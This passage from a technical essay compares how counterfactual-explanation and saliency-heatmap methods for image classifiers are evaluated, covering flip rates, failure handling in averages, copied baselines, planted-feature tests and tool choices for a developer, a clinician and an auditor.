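6. Add baselines with predictable results. These include a random pixel ranking for heatmaps, and the unedited photograph, an adversarial attack and a classifier with random weights for counterfactuals.
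7. Decide how failures will enter the averages.
8. Repeat the runs with different random noise and, if possible, with retrained classifiers.

Failures need the most thought. Suppose two methods edit 50 easy and 50 hard pictures, with these invented edit sizes (smaller is better):

| Method | Easy pictures | Hard pictures | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | No flips | 0.15 |

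Method B has the better average, but A makes smaller edits on every picture that both methods flip and also explains the other 50. The same problem occurs in real results. In the test by Chowdhury and colleagues, REVISE had the best FID and the smallest pixel changes on handwritten digits but reached the target class in only 2% of cases.

A fair report gives the flip rate over all attempts. It compares edit quality between two methods at a time, using only pictures that both flipped, because a single weak method can leave almost no pictures that every method flipped. The average time should include failed attempts.

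The spread shows which differences are large enough to matter. With 1,000 pictures and a flip rate of 97%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, so 97.2% and 97.6% are effectively the same. That margin covers only variation from the choice of pictures, and results can vary much more between classifiers.

### Five methods and every target class

Kareem and colleagues show how much these decisions matter. They reran five counterfactual methods on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained six network architectures for digits and three for photographs, and generated counterfactuals for 100 pictures towards every possible target class.

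Two of the methods come from the Alibi software library. Alibi-CF is a pixel search similar to that of Wachter and colleagues, and Alibi-Proto-CF guides the search with an autoencoder and a typical example of the target class. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search the latent space of a GAN. Min-Edit uses only the classifier's output, C-Min-Edit also penalises distance from the original, and PIECE replaces features that are unusual for the target class.

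The table gives the percentage of targets that each method reached, and the percentage of pictures for which it reached at least one.

| Method | Digits, all targets | Digits, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Min-Edit | 61.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| PIECE | 27.2 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 99.0 |
| Alibi-CF | 60.6 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
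| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2 | 100.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |

On digits, PIECE reached 27% of the targets, but it reached at least one target for 79% of the pictures. Counting only the easiest target for each picture would therefore give a success rate almost three times as high as counting all nine. If each target had an independent 27% chance, about 94% of pictures would have at least one success. The actual figure is lower, which means that failures are concentrated in certain pictures or networks.

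The failures also cluster on certain pairs of classes. PIECE succeeded in 57% of attempts to turn a 4 into a 9, but in only 9% of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6. Excluding searches that timed out raised these figures to 78% and 17%, so time limits explain only part of the problem. Kareem and colleagues identify two other causes. Some searches seemed to get stuck because their settings were too restrictive, and bugs in the original code sometimes produced wrong results before the time limit. The 27% figure therefore fairly describes the current software, but it may understate what the idea behind PIECE could achieve.

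A software problem may even have changed the ranking. Alibi-CF failed almost completely on one digit network, whose weights the researchers had converted between two programming frameworks. If it reached no targets there, it averaged about 73% over the other five networks, higher than any method's average over all six. The other methods might also do better without that network, so Alibi-CF isn't necessarily the best method. But its published average of 61% understates its normal performance and obscures its failure on that one network.

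For the other eight networks, the researchers trained separate versions for each framework. On CIFAR-10, two pairs of supposedly equivalent networks differed in accuracy by 4.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Some of the difference between the Alibi methods and the GAN methods may therefore come from the classifiers.

Averaging only over successful attempts also makes PIECE look faster than it is. The table shows mean times on digits, presumably in seconds. Its last column divides the mean time over all attempts by the success rate.

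| Method | Successes only | All attempts | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 9.6 | 19.4 | 31 |
| PIECE | 10.6 | 28.5 | 105 |
| C-Min-Edit | 20.7 | 33.8 | 49 |
| Alibi-CF | 66.2 | 54.7 | 90 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 96.0 | 111.4 | 166 |

PIECE is almost as fast as Min-Edit if we count only successes, but it takes more than three times as long per usable result and falls from second to fourth. Kareem and colleagues call the difference between the first two averages minimal, but that is hard to accept in PIECE's case.

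No method was best on every measure. On both datasets, C-Min-Edit reached the most targets and Min-Edit was the fastest. Measured by L2 distance, Alibi-CF made the smallest edits to digits and PIECE made the smallest edits to photographs. Alibi-Proto-CF had the best IM1 score, which compares how well autoencoders for the two classes reconstruct the edited image. But it had the worst score on Moran's I, which detects broken-up pixel patterns.

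The IM1 averages are also unstable. On digits, PIECE's average was 3.03, with a standard deviation of 10.57. IM1 can't be negative, so a few extreme pictures must dominate that average, and a median would have been more useful.

The plausibility metrics were only weakly correlated. On digits, the rank correlation between IM1 and a measure of structural similarity to real pictures of the target class was 0.014. With 22,877 counterfactuals, even a correlation this small is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but one ranking accounts for only about 0.02% of the variation in the other. The highest reported correlation between two plausibility metrics was 0.262, for Moran's I and structural similarity.

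### A protocol for ImageNet

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* proposes a protocol for full-sized photographs and applies it to diffusion methods on ImageNet. It takes 50 validation images from each of six classes and edits each one towards 11 target classes, which gives 3,300 attempted edits per classifier and setting. It repeats this for seven classifiers, including one with random weights, and for four versions of the method.

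The paper recommends reporting flip rate, oracle target accuracy, LPIPS and FID. Oracle target accuracy is the share of edited pictures that other classifiers, trained on the same data, assign to the target class. The paper recommends it over the oracle score of Hvilshøj and colleagues, which also goes up when two networks agree on the wrong class. The paper uses several networks as oracles because any one can be mistaken.

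The two accuracy scores differed widely for ConvNeXt, one of the most accurate classifiers in the test. 95% of its edits reached the target class, but the other trained networks recognised that class in only 28% to 54% of the edited pictures. For a robust classifier, the flip rate was lower, at 84%, but the other networks recognised the target in 66% to 76% of cases. The paper concludes that most edits for ordinary classifiers were adversarial. However, a low score from any oracle trained on the true labels could also mean that the method faithfully exposed a feature that only one classifier uses.

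The classifier with random weights is a control that most studies of counterfactuals lack. The main version of the method also uses gradients from a second, robust classifier, an idea from DVCE. As expected, none of its edits changed the random network's prediction to the target class, but the trained networks assigned 14% to 23% of the edited pictures to that class. When the researchers removed the robust classifier's gradients, this fell to 4% or less. Most of the meaningful changes had therefore come from the robust classifier rather than the network being examined.

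The choice of target class also affected the flip rate. The DVCE study had used one closely related target for each original class, such as leopard for cheetah. With the ten other targets, the flip rate fell from 90% to 55% for a Swin transformer, but only from 99% to 96% for AlexNet, an older network. A comparison limited to related classes would have missed most of the difference between these two classifiers.

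### One results table across four datasets

Guo and colleagues tested MaskDiME on faces, street scenes and ImageNet photographs. Their tables compare the same methods on very different tasks, which is rare. The flip rates below are in percent. BDD100K contains street scenes classified as "drive on" or "slow down", and a sorrel is a reddish-brown horse.

| Method | CelebA smile | CelebA-HQ smile | BDD100K | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
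|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2 | 97.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 99.0 | – | – | 14.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| ACE, $\ell_1$ version | 97.6 | 95.0 | 99.9 | 47.0 | 85.0 | 77.0 |
| ACE, $\ell_2$ version | 84.3 | 95.0 | 99.9 | 81.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| RCSB | 99.8 | 98.9 | – | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A method's success on CelebA smiles is almost no guide to its success on ImageNet. On smiles, five of the six methods have success rates within three points of each other, but on ImageNet's sorrels and zebras, the same five range from 0% to 99.7%. The $\ell_1$ version of ACE leads the other version by 13 points on smiles and trails it by 34 on sorrels and zebras.

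DiME evidently scored zero because it damaged the pictures without producing the target animal. Its FID on sorrels and zebras is 222.9, compared with 3.17 on smiles. Its SimSiam similarity to the original pictures is only 0.19, and would be higher if the edits had been too small.

This may be due to the method or to its settings. In MaskDiME's ablation on smiles, the flip rate depended heavily on guidance strength. Guo and colleagues chose that strength separately for each kind of data by looking at sample results, using 8 for CelebA, 14 for street scenes and 6.5 for ImageNet. The results table doesn't show whether DiME was also tuned for each kind of data.

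The comparison between MaskDiME and RCSB also depends on settings. The region-constraint paper tested RCSB with three main configurations, which let it edit 10%, 20% or 30% of the picture. Guo and colleagues copied the results for the 10% configuration.

| Sorrel and zebra | Flip rate | FID | SimSiam similarity | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB, 10% of the picture | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
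| RCSB, 20% | 97.4% | 9.5 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| RCSB, 30% | 99.7% | 13.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

With 30% of the picture available, RCSB matches MaskDiME's flip rate and still has a much better FID. MaskDiME still leads in similarity and COUT, so neither method is better on all four scores. The five-point advantage in the published table therefore results from the choice of operating point. To compare such methods properly, testers should vary each method's main setting and plot flip rate against edit quality.

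### Where the baseline numbers came from

Guo and colleagues state that they took most baseline results from earlier papers. Their ImageNet scores for DiME, FastDiME and DVCE come from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, which copied its ACE scores from the study that introduced LDCE. Comparing ACE with MaskDiME therefore means comparing experiments by different groups, which may have prepared and selected the images differently.

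Rerunning a baseline doesn't guarantee that it uses the best settings. The region-constraint researchers could not fully reproduce the DVCE protocol, so they adapted DVCE to their own protocol. They tuned its guidance on a subset of the zebra and sorrel pictures, then used the same setting for all three pairs. DVCE flipped 57.8% of decisions on the pair used for tuning and about 99% on the others, so tuning for that pair can't explain its success elsewhere. But DVCE's creators might have found better settings.

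Copying can also make one measurement look like several. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), the row for DiVE on CelebA-HQ smiles contains only an FID of 107.0. Guo and colleagues list the same number in their table and credit it to earlier work. Two papers that agree to the last digit have almost certainly reprinted one result, so their agreement is not evidence that the result is reproducible.

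A copied score can also lose its context. Guo and colleagues reprint DiVE's two FID scores on CelebA smiles but leave the flip rates blank. Their readers would see that the longer search has the worse FID, but not that it also doubled the flip rate.

Compute limits can distort FID in a similar way. The region-constraint paper also tested its guidance with other methods of filling in image regions, limiting each to 24 GPU-hours per task. One method finished about 2,000 pictures, another 800 and a third 400. FID tends to be higher for smaller samples, so the slowest method's poor score of 63.8 on zebras and sorrels is partly due to its speed. Scoring the same 400 pictures for all three would have prevented speed from affecting the quality comparison.

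### Turning the edit into a heatmap

All the methods in those tables produce counterfactuals. Comparing a counterfactual with a heatmap first requires something that both can do. The simplest solution is to turn the edit into a difference map by adding up the absolute colour changes at each pixel:

$$D_p = \sum_{c} |x'_{p,c} - x_{p,c}|$$

where $p$ is a pixel and $c$ runs over the three colours. The result has the same format as a saliency map, so a tester can apply the same localisation and deletion tests to both.

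But a large change isn't necessarily important. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that generation artefacts can dominate a difference map even if they hardly affect the classifier. For example, if an edit subtly closes the smiling woman's mouth but also alters the background a lot, the background ranks first in the difference map.

A variation on COUT makes this error measurable. Instead of copying the most changed pixels first, a tester can copy them in the heatmap's order and compare the two curves. For three equally large regions, invented probabilities might look like this:

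| Regions copied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not smiling", heatmap order (mouth, hair, background) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| "Not smiling", difference order | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The areas under the curves are 0.73 and 0.21, so the heatmap is much better at locating the change that mattered. But this test depends on one particular counterfactual and on the classifier's response to partly edited pictures. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) similarly generates a counterfactual, computes an attribution map for the pair of images, and uses the pair to evaluate the map.

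Another remedy is to weight each change by its effect on the classifier. *GANMEX* does this by giving Integrated Gradients a target-class image as its baseline, so pixels that changed without affecting the output receive little attribution. Both explanations then address why the classifier chose one class rather than another. However, the score no longer tests the counterfactual alone, because Integrated Gradients has reweighted its changes.

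Each kind of explanation can be used to produce the other. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) computes a saliency map by searching for the region that changes the output most when a generative model fills it with plausible content. The region-constraint paper used existing heatmaps to choose where RCSB could edit, then scored 11 heatmap methods by the resulting counterfactuals. On zebras and sorrels, with 20% of the image open to editing, regions from the plain gradient gave the highest flip rate (98.4%) but the worst FID (15.2). Integrated Gradients had a flip rate of 97.4% and an FID of 9.5, and Grad-CAM had 87.1% and 14.1. A heatmap method can score well on this test by selecting regions where the generator can easily paint the new animal, which may not be where the classifier found evidence for the old one.

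Turning a counterfactual edit into a heatmap also discards how the image changed, which is the information a saliency map lacks. If the edit paints a red pepper green, the heatmap shows where the pixels changed but not that they turned green.

### Finding the same planted feature

A planted feature, such as the copyright tag, lets the tester compare the two explanations without converting one into the other. The tester measures what share of the heatmap's total score and what share of the counterfactual's total change fall on the tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes an example in which one counterfactual for a smile classifier leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque. A difference image beside it shows the change. The study discusses such counterfactuals as an alternative to LRP heatmaps.

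The test needs a control classifier that doesn't use the tag. Suppose the tag covers 2% of the picture. For a classifier that relies on it, 30% of the heatmap and 60% of the edit fall on the tag. Both methods seem to have found it. For a classifier that ignores the tag, the figures are 25% and 5%. The heatmap evidently marks the tag mostly because it has sharp edges, and only the counterfactual distinguishes the two classifiers. (These numbers are again invented.)

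*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) uses a similar design for heatmaps on medical images. It compares a normal model shown images with a tag, a model that has learned to associate the tag with one class, and that same model shown images without the tag. Testing a counterfactual method under the same three conditions would be straightforward.

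Researchers who test explanations by planting features in images usually choose compact, visible marks, which suit heatmaps, whereas a planted colour or texture would suit counterfactuals. A fair test should include both kinds of feature, because the choice can determine which method scores better.

### Giving people the same task

In the most direct comparison, two groups of people do the same task, one with heatmaps and the other with counterfactuals. Mertes and colleagues did this with X-rays, and Goyal and colleagues did it with bird images. This is the only approach that measures what readers learn, but the results apply only to the task and readers tested, and a study can test only a few methods.

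Simulated participants can help choose those methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model on what a participant would see, including the explanation, and measure how well it answers the study's questions on new cases. They tried this on three tasks: predicting a classifier's output, judging whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and detecting errors in the training data. Large differences between the simulated participants matched differences between people, but Chen and colleagues advise against relying on small differences. Their models also don't reproduce human biases.

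With images, a neural network could also score well using an explanation that looks blank to a person, because it could detect an adversarial pattern that people can't see. A simulation can therefore rule out explanations that lack the necessary information, but it can't show that people will find the information in the others.

### A choice for three users

Bender and colleagues note that whether an explanation is good depends on its use. Three invented cases show how the same evidence can lead to different choices.

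Suppose a developer suspects that a face classifier has learned a shortcut but doesn't know which one. She has the weights, a diffusion model for faces and a few days. She should start with gradient maps, because they take seconds and would probably reveal a compact mark in a corner. If the maps highlight only the face, she needs counterfactuals. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example in which heatmaps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" classifiers mark the same area, while counterfactuals show that the two classifiers respond in opposite ways.

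SCE is a good choice for her because it had the highest gain on all four tasks with a planted or induced correlation, and it looks for several different edits per picture. First she should plant a tag in some training pictures, train a test classifier on them, and check that SCE finds the tag. Once she suspects that her classifier relies on a real feature, she should change only that feature in new pictures and measure the classifier's response. If she finds nothing, the classifier may still have a shortcut that her method can't show.

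A clinician has one chest X-ray that a classifier has labelled as pneumonia, and needs an explanation for that patient within seconds. An average flip rate is of little use here, because the clinician may want to know why the classifier predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure, and that pair could be one of the difficult ones. Grad-CAM is the safer default because it always returns a map, needs no generator, and shows an expert where to look.

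The hospital could offer a counterfactual as a second view if it has measured the flip rate for each pair of diagnoses and checked the method on a classifier with random weights. The display should label the edited scan as synthetic and indicate when the search for a counterfactual has failed. The favourable results with lay people are not enough evidence to make counterfactuals the default for radiologists. Neither a counterfactual nor a saliency map can show whether the diagnosis is right.

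Suppose an auditor has 100,000 face photographs and full access to the classifier. At the speeds in the earlier timing comparison, generating counterfactuals for all of them would take about 32 hours with MaskDiME, or 31 with FiRe, including the time to train FiRe's generator. But a person who spent ten seconds looking at each one would need 278 hours.

She should sample instead. If a shortcut affects 1% of the photographs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected photograph. A shortcut may be concentrated in one group, so she could divide the photographs into 20 groups by source, age or predicted class and draw 300 from each. MaskDiME would need about two hours for these 6,000 photographs, so she would have no reason to train a new generator for FiRe. Reviewing the photographs would take about 17 hours. She should separately list those on which the search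 failed and inspect their heatmaps, since some may contain an unusual shortcut.

If the sample suggests that the classifier relies on a copyright tag, she can test this on the full collection with a program that pastes the tag onto every photograph and compares the classifier's output before and after. That takes 200,000 forward passes, or less than two minutes on a GPU that runs 2,000 per second.
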